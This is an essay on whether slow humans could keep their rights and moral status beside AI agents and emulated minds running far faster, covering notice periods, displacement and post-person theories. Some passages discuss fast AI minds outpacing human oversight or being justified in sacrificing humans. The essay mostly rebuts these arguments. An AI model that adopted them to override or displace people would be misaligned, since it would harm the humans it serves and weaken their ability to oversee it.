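# The legal and moral status of slow humans in a society of much faster minds

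## What a large gap in speed of thought would do to slow people

Slow humans are people who cannot or will not speed up their thinking, and who live at ordinary biological speed while most of the thinking and trading around them happens hundreds or thousands of times faster. The fast minds could be AI agents, enhanced humans, or emulated brains (software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does). The problem for moral and legal philosophy is whether slow humans could keep their rights, property and safety, and what would justify the burden that protecting them would place on the fast minds.

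Slow people would be much like pedestrians beside a motorway, who can be killed there even though the drivers have nothing against them. This is only an analogy, and "pedestrian" in the sense of a slow person is not an established legal category, though traffic law has rules for ordinary pedestrians.

### Speed, intelligence and power

People who write about fast minds often confuse gaps in speed, intelligence and power. The speed ratio measures the gap in speed. It is how much subjective time (time as the mind itself experiences it) a fast mind gets for each unit of human time, or how much computational time if the mind is a machine that may experience nothing. A gap in intelligence is a difference in which problems minds can solve, however long they have. A gap in power is a difference in what they can bring about, which depends on their money, the machines they control and the people who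 have to obey them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated speed from intelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes it, a "speed superintelligence" does what a human does, only faster, while a "quality superintelligence" can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't, and need not be faster. A speed superintelligence of average ability is something like a competent clerk who gets three years to prepare for tomorrow's meeting. She will have read everything relevant, but the others at the meeting may still be able to follow all her reasoning.

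The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge treated a large difference in speed as a difference in kind. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that running mental simulations of the world at much higher speeds would carry us as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. This view has some merit. A person with pencil, paper and endless patience can carry out the steps of any computer program, so in principle a slow mind can reach any answer that a clever machine can, which makes cleverness look like a matter of speed. In practice, the person would die before finishing a long program, without having understood any of it.

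Speed and intelligence also have different sources. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems against human abilities, classes processing speed as only partly cognitive. A system can finish a task sooner by using a better strategy, but also by running on better hardware or a faster network. The owner of a fast mind can therefore make it faster by moving it to a better machine, without changing what it knows or how well it reasons.

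Faster or more intelligent minds need not have more power. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), an economist's forecast of a world full of emulated brains ("ems"), is the best example. Its ems have recognisably human minds, copied from very able people, and typically run at 1,000 times human speed. They earn wages close to the cost of the hardware they run on, while slow humans live comfortably on the margins, rather like retirees. In this scenario the speed gap is enormous, the gap in intelligence is one already familiar among humans, and the slow may be wealthier than the fast.

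Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so those with more money could buy more speed. He also expects managers to run fast, faster ems to enjoy higher status, and rulers to use extra speed to hold on to their position. Although speed and power are different things, those with one would tend to have the other.

### The arithmetic

A fast mind's subjective time equals calendar time multiplied by the speed ratio. At a ratio of 1,000, one human day is 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years.

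| Human time | At 100 times | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A night's sleep (8 hours) | 33 days | 11 months | 910 years |
| One day | 100 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| A 30-day notice period | 8.2 years | 82 years | 82,000 years |
| A four-year term of office | 400 years | 4,000 years | 4 million years |

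Many leases and contracts depend on notice periods, which would mean very different things to fast and slow parties. If fast minds think a thousand times faster than humans, a landlord who gives a fast tenant thirty days' notice gives them about 82 years as the tenant experiences it. If fast parties write "thirty days" into a contract and mean thirty days as they experience them, a slow human gets about 43 minutes' notice.

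Waiting would also burden the fast minds. If a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human asks a question and gets the answer an hour later, it experiences a wait of six weeks. If it gives the human a week to think, it waits nineteen years. Pausing to let slow people catch up would mean waits like these, which are the main reason to expect that fast minds would rather not do it.

Bostrom's own illustration uses a ratio of 10,000. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, a human friend drops a teacup and the fast mind watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A cup that falls from hand height takes about half a second, so an hour and a half is nearer the mark. There is still time for the nap.)

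Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses slow-motion video for the same purpose. He had found that when people asked him for a single story of how AI might go wrong, they thought of a way to prevent that particular outcome and relaxed. So he began showing them a video of people at a railway station, slowed until they hardly move and seem about as lively as plants, which is how people would look to much faster AI systems. He asks viewers to imagine such systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than humans for a year.

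The figure of ten million comes from dividing the billion or so cycles a computer chip completes in a second by the hundred or so times a brain cell can fire. It is open to objection because it compares parts, when what matters is how long a whole thought takes. Some people who like the argument would rather use a ratio of 100. A much smaller ratio than ten million is enough to make people seem motionless. The people on the platform in the video already look like statues, and one viewer worked out from the frame rates that the scene is slowed only about 26 times.

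Hanson's figures are the most useful for thinking about a whole society because they cover a range of speeds. His typical em, the kilo-em, runs at 1,000 times human speed, but speeds clump into classes, each about eight times faster than the one below. That puts roughly three steps between a human and a typical em. A slow human in such a world would deal with somewhat faster neighbours, who would in turn deal with others who found those neighbours slow.

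### What speed of thought cannot hurry

Hanson stresses that physical processes, such as concrete setting, would still take time, and he denies that fast thinking by itself would do much for economic growth. He expects the em economy to double every few weeks because factories could copy their own mass in about that time. Three weeks would feel like 57 years to a kilo-em, which thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so growth that would bewilder a human would seem leisurely to kilo-em workers. Moving goods across a city would seem painfully slow to them. They would also need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, since a signal takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, which they would experience as a tenth of a second.

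Bodies are even harder to speed up. Moving the same machine 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the kinetic energy, so a fast mind that takes over an ordinary drone or digger is still limited to the machine's normal speed, which would seem very slow to it.

Limits on how fast experiments can run protect slow people less than one might hope, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. It grants that drug trials on humans and experiments that must follow one another cannot go much faster. But researchers with vast amounts of thinking time could simulate some experiments, learn more from old data, and design the remaining trials extremely well. Research in mathematics and computer science would hardly have to wait for physical processes.

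The same paper has a thought experiment about the people left behind, in which the technological change of the last hundred years came at its actual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. That corresponds to a tenfold gap. At a ratio of 1,000, the waking day would be about one minute long.

Physical limits protect slow people best where the thing at stake is physical. Nobody can demolish a house in a millisecond, but someone can sell or mortgage it that quickly, or change the rule that determines who owns it, because title, price, contract and law are all information. A slow human's body is physical too, but most of what protects it is information, which can change much faster than the body can.

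### People who cannot speed up and people who choose not to

Some people would be unable to speed up, perhaps because they lack the money, their brains don't suit the procedure, or no one has made it work yet. Others could speed up but would decline. The two groups have different claims. Someone who cannot speed up can ask for accommodation, much as a person who cannot climb the stairs to a courtroom can ask for a ramp. Someone who refuses is more like a member of a religious community that does without cars. She can ask to be left alone, but others will reply that she accepted the disadvantages when she chose that life.

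*Iterate the Game*, the closing chapter of a book on voluntary cooperation among humans and AIs, expects such refusals. When growth becomes very rapid, it says, some people will expand as fast as they can and others will live within a comfortable surplus. The first group will have more descendants and come to account for most activity, so those who refuse will become a small minority even if everyone respects their choice.

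The reply that slow people chose their disadvantages is weaker than it sounds, because of what becoming faster involves. In Hanson's scenario, the first brain scans destroy the brain. A person who declines one may doubt that the resulting emulation would be her, and no experiment will settle that for her. If a later scan leaves the brain intact, the original wakes up as slow as before, and her fast copy begins a separate life. Enhancing a living brain avoids both problems but may change the values by which the person would judge the result. Children whose parents refuse on their behalf also grow up slow without having chosen it.

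A person's choice to speed up may not be free if refusing means losing her livelihood. If slow people can no longer earn a living, rent a home or vote with any effect, very few of them will remain unwilling for long.

### Four ways to be overrun without malice

Being overrun here means losing resources, standing or safety as a side effect of fast activity that nobody aimed at you. It can happen without robbery or hatred, and at least four forms of it can happen without anyone breaking the law.

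Many goods would probably get cheaper in a fast economy, but fast minds can bid up the price of things they also want and nobody can quickly make more of, such as land, electricity and cooling water. For example, a company that runs fast minds might offer forty times what a building near a power station is worth as housing. If the landlord sells, a retired teacher who rents a flat there has to find another home. Her pension rises only once a year, and if the economy doubles every month, it grows about 4,000-fold in that time, so her pension could fall far behind rents. If she had owned the building, the sale would have made her rich, so this kind of loss falls on people who have to buy or rent.

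Fast minds can also claim unowned things first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a party with a temporary technological lead might file patents on an unprecedented scale, put solar farms on the high seas, or take resources in space. The law on much of this is unsettled, and *Iterate the Game* sees no single obvious way to divide up space. Suppose a coastal town has been discussing an offshore wind farm for two years. Over one weekend, which is five and a half years to them, fast surveyors map the seabed and file for every workable site. The case is awkward because the townspeople still own everything they owned on Friday. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes of resources in space, one party could come to dominate the others without making them any worse off in absolute terms.

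Rules can change again before slow people have responded to the last change. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), a paper on how AI systems fit into societies, calls the underlying problem "temporal asymmetry": AI can carry out in days a policy change that would take an organisation months, while laws and customs change over months or years. Suppose an exchange run by fast minds revises its rules forty times between a small saver's monthly statements. To the fast minds, each revision comes two years after the last and follows ample debate, so the pace does not seem rushed. The saver may have a formal right to comment on all forty revisions, but too little time to use it before the rules change again. The paper warns that legitimacy erodes when people find the channels for taking part in decisions bypassed or useless.

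Fast minds can take silence for consent. Suppose a storage firm tells its customers that anyone who doesn't object within thirty days accepts its new terms. Many firms do this now, and it is tolerable because the letters are rare. But a firm that thinks a thousand times faster than its customers has 82 years of its own time to draft letters in those thirty days. It could send a thousand, each with a fair deadline, and no customer could read them all. If the firm counts the thirty days on its own clock, a customer has about 43 minutes to object before she loses her rights. Silence is evidence of agreement only when the silent person had a real chance to speak, and calendar deadlines alone don't guarantee that chance.

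### Moral status and legal status

Whether any of this wrongs slow people depends partly on their moral status. A being's moral status is how much, and in what way, it matters for its own sake in deciding what others may do to it. Its legal status is the set of rights, powers and duties that a legal system gives it. In the moral sense, a person is a being that can act on reasons and be held responsible for what it does. Lawyers use "person" more widely, for anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name.

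A limited company has legal status without moral status. It can own land and sue, but a judge who dissolves it does no wrong to the company itself, only perhaps to the people who depended on it. The reverse case is much uglier. Enslaved people in the American South before the Civil War had full moral status, but courts denied them the right to own property and, in nearly all matters, the right to sue, while still punishing them for crimes and so treating them as able to answer for their acts.

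Legal and moral status can also have different grounds. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems certain legal rights, including the right to bring tort claims (claims for compensation after a wrongful injury), because humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both. This argument is based on human safety and would hold even if no AI mattered morally for its own sake. Moral status also does not require a particular form of legal status. The Forethought paper accepts that digital beings with moral standing should perhaps have political representation, but notes that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most of the power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest.

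Legal status also needs simple cutoffs, even though moral status may have none. *Iterate the Game* uses the example of the age of consent to contracts and much else, which is often set at eighteen. People's judgment doesn't suddenly improve on that birthday, but a simple line that everyone knows is stable in a way that a more accurate one would not be. A legislature could draw a similar line at some speed of thought. A slow human might then lose the right to sign a contract within a day, though her moral status had not changed. The retired teacher, meanwhile, had the same legal rights as her landlord and kept them all, but still had to leave her home.

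## The view that all persons have equal moral status, however fast others think

On this view, the retired teacher who had to leave her flat is the moral equal of every fast mind that wanted the building. Fast minds may outbid her, as people of equal status outbid one another every day, but they may not kill her, experiment on her or override her decisions on the ground that she counts for less. Most people already believe something like this about each other, and hardly anyone thinks a quick-witted neighbour has a stronger right to life than a slow-witted one. It is unclear whether the belief would still be justified if the gap were far larger than any between humans today.

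Philosophers have argued over this view since 2009, mostly in debates about human enhancement in general and seldom about speed. They ask whether genetic engineering or brain implants could turn people into post-persons, hypothetical beings whose moral status is higher than an ordinary person's. According to Powell's *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, nearly everyone in the debate accepts that giving a dog human powers of reason and self-awareness would raise its status. They disagree about whether enhancement could raise a human's status in the same way.

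### Buchanan's single threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan opened the debate with *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). His 2011 book *Beyond Humanity?* lists the fear of beings with a higher moral status than ours among the most important worries about enhancement, but he doubts that such beings are possible. He first distinguishes moral standing, which a being has if it counts in its own right, from moral status, which is comparative. A sheep and a shepherd both have standing, but the shepherd has the higher status.

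His argument then runs in four steps, most of which Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, quotes before attacking them:

1. The moral status of persons is a threshold concept. Wealth is different, because another pound always makes you a little richer.
2. A being crosses the threshold if it has the capacity for practical reason and mutual accountability, which means that it can act on reasons, give them to others and answer for what it does.
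3. Once a being has this capacity, how well it uses it makes no difference to its status.
4. So all persons have the same status, and if you improve a person's reasoning you get an enhanced person, not a being of a higher kind.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Buchanan supports with familiar evidence. People already differ a great deal in how well they reason, and this doesn't tempt us to stop thinking of them as equals.

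Buchanan (2012), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, also explains why having the capacity to be accountable for reasons should matter so much more than its degree. He calls his position Kantian, after Immanuel Kant, who based the respect we owe people on their ability to reason about what to do. If a being can be accountable for reasons, we have to reason with it instead of manipulating it, we need a special justification for coercing it, and we may hold it responsible for what it does. All of this applies once a being can understand a reason and respond to it. It is hard to see what further duty of this kind we would owe to a being that responds better.

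Slow people pass this test easily, even though consulting them can take a fast mind a long time. Suppose a fast mind wants to lay a cable through a slow man's garden and asks whether he objects. He thinks about it for a week and answers that the digging would kill his pear tree. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the fast mind has waited the equivalent of nineteen years. But the man has given a relevant reason, and he can change his mind if the fast mind shows him that the roots lie elsewhere.

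### Why a threshold and not a scale

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls based equality on the capacity for moral personality, meaning the ability to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. People have this capacity to different degrees, but Rawls argued that it can still ground equal status because it is a "range property". He compared it to being inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge.

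Points inside a circle are all equally inside it, though they lie at different distances from the centre. This shows that equality in one respect can rest on inequality in another, but not that we ought to care about being inside the circle, since we could just as well rank the points by distance. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) summarises a version of this objection from the philosopher Stan Husi. Suppose a being has just enough of whatever property matters for status. If it loses a little of that property, it is no longer a person, with enormous consequences for what others may do to it. If it gains the same amount, or a thousand times as much, its status stays the same. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to take seriously without a compelling reason for it.

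*Respect and the Basis of Equality* (Carter, 2011) defends a threshold for equal status by arguing that respecting people requires treating them as "opaque", attending only to their outward features as agents. Once we know that someone is an agent, respect means not going on to grade her powers of reasoning. Imagine a polling clerk who gives each voter a short intelligence test and weights the votes by the results. The voters would have good reason to feel insulted even if the test were perfectly accurate, because the clerk has no business testing their intelligence.

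In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) has since defended range properties against the usual objections. He accepts that the underlying differences of degree are real, but says that people construct moral or political status and ought to base it on the range property, not directly on those differences. This answers Husi if we accept Carter's idea of respect, but someone who thinks the best reasoners deserve more will not see why politeness about people's abilities should settle the matter.

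Fast minds would find it unusually hard not to notice a slow person's capacities. The long delay before each reply would reveal her speed, and a fast mind might learn a good deal about her intelligence from a single letter. But however much they knew, fast minds could still exercise the restraint that opacity requires in Carter's argument. A doctor who knows that her neighbour has early dementia can likewise treat his vote as equal to hers.

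### A second threshold

If passing a threshold gives us higher moral status than other animals, there might be a further threshold that we don't reach. The philosopher David DeGrazia made this objection to Buchanan with a story set in 2145. By then, genetic modification has produced a population of people who typically learn ten or twelve languages. They easily see how their upbringing and biology push them towards certain beliefs, and they are impartial whenever morality requires it. They regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They think so quickly, and with so little distraction, that their moral judgements are as reliable in a crisis as they are after leisurely reflection.

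These people start to wonder whether ordinary humans have the same status as they do. Some think not, and propose that ordinary humans may be sacrificed for the general good, much as we now sacrifice animals. DeGrazia isn't sure they are right. He claims only that they have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals.

Buchanan would reply that we can be accountable and animals can't. DeGrazia answers that accountability comes in degrees too. A well-trained dog is a little accountable, since we can expect it to come when we call and not to bite our friends, and a small child is accountable for not hitting other children. We don't treat either as a full moral agent, because they are so much less accountable than we are. The people of 2145 could deny that we are full moral agents for the same reason.

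Buchanan seems right that even the cleverest dogs are not accountable for reasons. A dog can learn the rule that it must stay off the sofa, but nobody asks it to justify the rule or expects it to object that the rule is unfair. Children are a better example for DeGrazia, because they become accountable gradually. This blurs the lower boundary of personhood, but it gives us no evidence of another boundary higher up.

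Buchanan also thinks that DeGrazia has to choose between two unattractive positions. DeGrazia can give up thresholds and say that the more capable of any two accountable beings has the higher status, which would rank every pair of humans. Or he can keep thresholds, but then he has to say where the upper one lies, and he has no account of that. Buchanan thinks that the beings of 2145 are more admirable than we are, as a saint is more admirable than most of her neighbours, but that they don't have higher status.

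DeGrazia replied to this in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), calling it somewhat arbitrary to make accountability the only thing that matters. Philosophers have also proposed awareness of oneself over time, agency, symbolic thought and a broader kind of moral agency. DeGrazia finds these no less plausible and points out that they come in many forms and degrees. He tentatively prefers to drop levels of status and say that every being that can feel has the same status, while differences in their interests justify some differences in treatment. This would not make slow people much safer if fast minds had more or stronger interests, for example because their welfare adds up over far more subjective time.

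### How many lives would justify a killing

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, Jeff McMahan (2009) tries to say what a higher moral status would consist of. People often describe humans as inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one human to benefit others. McMahan doubts that many of us believe this literally, since most people would allow killing one innocent person if it were the only way to stop the murder of a great many others. They believe instead that persons are violable to a very low degree and animals to a much higher one.

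That leaves room for beings whom it is even harder to justify harming than it is to justify harming us. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who also live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. Suppose killing one innocent person is justified only if it saves about a thousand other innocent people. McMahan finds it plausible that saving only 950 supra-persons, or 900, might justify killing one of us, and that it might take saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000, to justify killing one supra-person.

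These numbers are illustrations, and the gap between them is rather small. A slow person would hardly notice if the number of lives that could justify her death fell from 1,000 to 900. But McMahan shows that the idea of a higher status is at least coherent. The comfortable alternative, a single threshold with all of us just above it and all the animals below, strikes him as "too congenial to be true".

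The suspicion is partly fair, since people tend to draw moral lines where it suits them. But the single threshold also protects people from one another, and the best reasoners have had to accept it even though a scale of moral status would have suited them better. It was in use long before anyone worried about post-persons.

McMahan also concedes a point that matters a great deal for slow people, since he suspects Buchanan is right that merely increasing our existing capacities would not produce a higher status. The capacities that plausibly set us apart from animals, such as self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons, grew out of animal capacities but are now different in kind. A supra-person would therefore need some new capacity that emerged in the same way. McMahan offers two candidates. One is a strong form of free will that many people think they have but many philosophers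 think they lack. The other is the power to experience another being's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view.

### Agar's case for post-persons, and against making them

Agar thinks that post-persons are likely to appear if people enhance themselves far enough. He distinguishes a strong threshold, beyond which no improvement affects status, from a weak one, beyond which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. His example is a language school that sorts students of Spanish into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in ability, but one who improves enough moves up. Perhaps all human beings are like the intermediate students. If so, we could not infer from our equality with one another that we are equal to minds far outside the human range.

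Agar argues by induction that there is probably a class of beings with higher moral status than persons. Rocks have no status, sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. Since there are already three levels within the range of minds we know, and practical reasoning has no upper limit, he thinks it would be surprising if there were no others in the vast range above us. He contrasts this with the search for intelligent life on other planets, where we have to generalise from one case instead of three.

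An obvious difficulty is that nobody can describe what qualifies a being for the fourth level of moral status. Agar thinks we should expect this. If the qualification is a way of reasoning, anyone who properly understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would already qualify. *Why we can't really say what post-persons are* makes the same point against DeGrazia, placing the fault in the audience rather than the descriptions. On his view, we should therefore defer to the judgement of sincere beings much cleverer than we are, as a moderately good mathematics student defers to a much better one.

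It is risky to recommend that slow people accept justifications they cannot follow. A group that wanted to use them for its own ends could claim that the justification was beyond their understanding, and they would have no way to tell whether the claim was sincere. A mathematics student has some protection against this, because she can check parts of the proof and her professor gains nothing by persuading her that 0.99 recurring equals 1.

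Agar doesn't want post-persons to exist, because they could rightly sacrifice ordinary humans. He assumes that they would always act morally. His worry is "supreme opportunities", which are chances to gain a great benefit by sacrificing a being that matters morally. Such opportunities are common, unlike emergencies in which we must sacrifice someone to prevent a disaster. For example, people kill monkeys in experiments to find treatments for human diseases, and many think this is justified. Ordinary humans would make excellent experimental subjects for post-persons descended from them. Agar doubts that the humans would get much in return, since hospitals don't give rhesus monkeys priority over human patients for Parkinson's treatments.

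Whether it would still be wrong to sacrifice a person after post-persons arrived depends on why it is wrong to sacrifice one person for another's benefit now. Agar considers two explanations. If it is wrong because the victim is capable of practical reason, it would still be wrong after post-persons arrived. If it is wrong because nobody involved has a higher status than the victim, their arrival would remove her protection. He prefers the second explanation because it fits the way we treat lower beings elsewhere, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys.

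The choice of examples weakens the argument, because the carrot and the monkey, unlike a person, cannot ask what justifies their treatment and reject the answer. A person strapped to a laboratory bench can object that she never agreed and that no one has given her a reason she could accept. Her objection is equally good whether the drug will cure her neighbour or a post-person. If this is why it is wrong to use people, their protection never came from being at the top of the ranking.

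Michael Hauskeller, another philosopher who replied to Agar, objects to ranking beings by moral status. He says that when we talk of moral status, we are mostly using a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant to us. A rock has zero status because it can't feel or think, so nothing anyone does to it affects it. An animal can suffer, and a person can also have her reasons ignored and her plans overruled. If Hauskeller is right, we can't infer higher levels of status from these lower ones. To establish a fourth level, we would have to find another way a being could be wronged, and a large unexplored range of capacities above ours doesn't make finding one any likelier.

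Hauskeller also holds that creating post-persons would not be wrong even if they had a higher status. Thomas Douglas agrees, though he has more sympathy for the idea of higher status. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he argues that Buchanan's answer to the worry about post-persons fails. He suggests instead that even if ordinary humans became less immune to permissible harm, immunity need not be worse distributed across all beings than before.

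Douglas (2012) replies to Agar in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*. Agar fears an unusual harm, that of becoming easier to harm permissibly. Douglas thinks Agar has not shown that this harm would go uncompensated. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat monkeys, and Agar has assumed that post-persons would never mistreat us. The right comparison is therefore with a world in which humans treat animals only as morality allows. If morality requires generous compensation for the animals we use, animals in that world might be no worse off than if humans did not exist.

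Even an uncompensated harm could be outweighed. Douglas imagines a godlike observer of a world that contains every animal except persons. If the observer created persons, the other animals' lives would get worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is far from clear that creating them would be wrong. The same might be true of post-persons, particularly if they were existing people who had improved themselves and so gained.

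Douglas's argument is a good reply to Agar's claim that nobody should create post-persons, but it offers little to the people who would live alongside them, because the benefits that outweigh their losses may go entirely to others. Slow people in a fast society would want to know what others are permitted to do to them now, and Douglas's argument would make sacrificing them as easy to justify as Agar's would.

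### Whether speed alone could raise a mind's status

Almost all of this concerns minds that are better than ours in several ways at once. A mind that is merely faster is a much simpler case. Suppose the retired teacher agrees to a brain scan, and an emulation of her now runs at 1,000 times her speed. The emulation has her memories, her sense of humour and her impatience with bank clerks. It can give and answer reasons exactly as well as she can, and it makes the same mistakes. The only difference in what they can do is that the emulation finishes sooner.

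On Buchanan's view, the teacher and the faster copy have equal status. McMahan's view gives the same result, because he requires a new kind of capacity for higher status, and running faster doesn't add one. The unintelligible justifications that Agar describes don't arise either. The teacher thinks in the same way as the copy, so she could follow any reason it finds convincing. Some of its arguments might be too long for her to read in her lifetime, but she could check any part she chose.

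*Weak transhumanism*, a paper on degrees of human enhancement, gives the related example of an enhancement that lets someone run at 100 miles an hour, and dismisses the idea that this would be any ground for changing the runner's moral status. Thinking is closer than running to what makes us persons, but the example is still a useful reminder that an extraordinary ability can be morally irrelevant.

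A status that changes with the hardware also seems odd. If speed raised moral status, the owner of the teacher's emulation could raise its status by moving it to a faster machine and lower it by slowing the machine to save electricity. At a tenth of human speed, the emulation would rank below the woman it was copied from, and a murderer could make his crime less serious by slowing the emulation before killing it.

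Suppose humans were the fast minds, and explorers found a creature that looked like a tree and thought a thousand times more slowly than we do. They asked it a question, and nineteen years later it finished a thoughtful and rather funny reply. It would be wrong for them to cut it down for timber after that, or to say that it mattered less than they did because they had grown old waiting. The great danger to the creature is that the explorers would never find out that it could answer. Slow people in a fast society would be in less danger of this, because the fast minds would at least know their own origins.

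Someone who holds that moral status rises smoothly with capacity, without thresholds, could still try to count speed by measuring how much reasoning a mind does in an hour. McMahan knows of no one who thinks that a being's protection should vary in proportion to its capacities, and the view would have the objectionable consequence of ranking people who think quickly above people who think carefully. Age is also a problem for this view, since a person of eighty has lived four times as long as a person of twenty but does not have a higher status.

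A better objection is that a mind that was at first only faster would come to differ in other ways. In one calendar year, the teacher's emulation has a thousand years to study, correct its faults and perhaps redesign itself. In DeGrazia's story, too, quick thinking helps to produce a better mind, because it is part of what makes people reliable under pressure. But any higher status in these cases would come from the capacities the mind had gained, not from its speed. Another mind could have the same thousand years and gain none, so we would still need evidence of the new capacities.

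Speed does bring a mind closer to two of McMahan's other conditions. An emulation that runs for eighty calendar years at 1,000 times human speed lives for 80,000 subjective years, so it has the greater longevity that he attributes to supra-persons, and perhaps more well-being to lose. Both conditions concern how much a mind has at stake. A person with fifty years to live has more at stake than a person with five, but most people think that murdering either is equally wrong.

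Gray rejects the assumption that greater capacities raise moral status. He argues that moral status depends on vulnerability, and that enhanced people will probably be able to control their own moods and pains with implants that act on particular brain cells. They would then be less vulnerable than we are and so have lower status. This strangely suggests that a person could lose moral status by learning to stay calm. Vulnerability is a better reason for giving someone extra protection than for ranking her above other people. In any case, Gray's argument applies only to minds that can control their feelings. A fast mind with ordinary feelings would be as vulnerable as anyone, and if it ran a thousand times faster than ours, a fault that hurt it for an hour would hurt it for about six weeks of its own time.

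So the case for ranking fast minds above slow people must identify a new kind of capacity, not just greater speed, and give a reason to think that this capacity matters morally in the way accountability does. Nobody has yet described a capacity that clearly meets both conditions. The closest is the direct experience of other minds that McMahan describes, but it is easier to see why a being with that capacity would make a better judge or friend than why it would be entitled to experiment on people.

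### Killing, using and displacing

If slow people have equal moral status, the rule against killing them is as strong as the rule against killing fast minds. If it takes saving a thousand lives to justify killing one innocent person, it takes a thousand whether the people saved are fast or slow, and no amount of cheaper electricity or extra computing would justify the killing. But emulations would be easy to copy, and if every copy is a person, one data centre might hold far more than a thousand people. Emergencies large enough to justify sacrificing a slow person could then become fairly common, even if everyone accepted that she was an equal.

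Equal status protects slow people more firmly against being used. Agar's supreme opportunities depend on there being post-persons. If there are none, fast minds may no more experiment on slow people without consent than a hospital may experiment on its patients. Buchanan's account also rules out some gentler kinds of use. A fast mind that has spent the equivalent of several years studying a slow neighbour may be able to word a request so that he is bound to agree. If it owes him reasons, it has to give him reasons he can examine and enough time to do so. Giving him no time treats him as a thing to be steered, but equal status doesn't determine how much time is enough, and each extra day means years of waiting for the fast mind.

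Equal status gives slow humans much less protection against being displaced. Landlords and tenants are moral equals today, and landlords still end tenancies. The retired teacher can demand that housing rules give her interests the same weight as anyone else's, and that her compensation not be set lower because she is slow. But her equality alone doesn't give her a right to stay in her flat. She would also need a rule of property or tenancy law that lets her stay, and fast minds would need some reason to keep it.

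Buchanan saw a similar gap. According to Gray, he worries mainly that enhanced people would have interests that conflict with ours, and he compares the two groups to people playing different card games. Bridge players may exclude someone who can only play Go Fish, a children's game, because she can't contribute to theirs, without judging her moral worth. Enhanced people might also make decisions for others for their own good, a possibility that Daniel Wikler has examined for civil liberties. The card game comparison is reassuring as long as the bridge club is one of many and she can play something else. If the club also controlled housing and food, its members could leave her homeless while still calling her their equal.

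## The view that the interests of fast minds outweigh those of slow ones

A retired teacher and the fast minds that want her building could be moral equals and still have very different amounts at stake. A nurse who treats a broken leg before a sprained wrist doesn't rank one patient above the other. If fast minds live through far more in a month than slow people do, anything that helps or harms them for a month may help or harm them more, and they will nearly always have the stronger claim, even without a higher moral status.

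### Counting welfare by the time a mind lives through

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) ask whether an emulated brain sentenced to four years in prison should serve four calendar years or four subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, four calendar years would be 4,000 years to the prisoner, while four subjective years would pass in about a day and a half. They also ask whether relieving a fast AI's pain is more urgent than relieving a human's. At the same speed, a minute's delay would mean nearly 17 more hours of pain for the AI.

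"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" proposes a principle of the subjective rate of time. Where the length of an experience matters in itself, the principle says that "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". It applies only to experiences, so it doesn't settle whether a lease should be measured in a fast mind's time or a slow one's. Subjective duration here depends on how fast a mind runs, not on how long an experience seems. A stimulant may make an hour seem long without letting the brain do any more thinking in that hour.

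Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the principle without arguing for it. Its defenders often point out that we measure happiness and suffering subjectively, and ask why time should be different. *The subject in subjective time*, an essay on adding up welfare, objects that this argument ignores the idea that time measures how much of an experience there is, and that it seems irrelevant to any theory of well-being other than hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain count.

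A better defence starts from a single life. Suppose the teacher's emulation has a toothache that lasts a week, and the owner speeds up the machine so that the week takes ten minutes. The emulation still lies awake for seven nights and makes the same complaints each morning. It is hard to believe that the owner has spared the emulation almost all the pain.

### Beings that gain more from the same resources

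The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged utilitarianism in 1974 by imagining a "utility monster", which gains so much from any sacrifice that maximising total happiness would mean sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could be such beings. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. They list nine ways to make one, including easy copying, low living costs, stronger pleasures, and desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

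Subjective speed is also on the list, but it differs from the others because the cost of running a mind rises roughly in proportion to its speed. The same hardware could therefore produce the same number of subjective years by running one mind at 1,000 times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed. Speed does, however, let one individual turn money into more life. A rich emulation could pay to live another thousand subjective years within a year, which a rich ninety-year-old human can't do.

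Shulman and Bostrom note that the possibility of speeding up a mind matters to people who think we have no duty to create new happy beings. Such people can ignore the welfare of copies that nobody has made yet, but they can't so easily ignore an existing mind that would gain a great deal from running faster.

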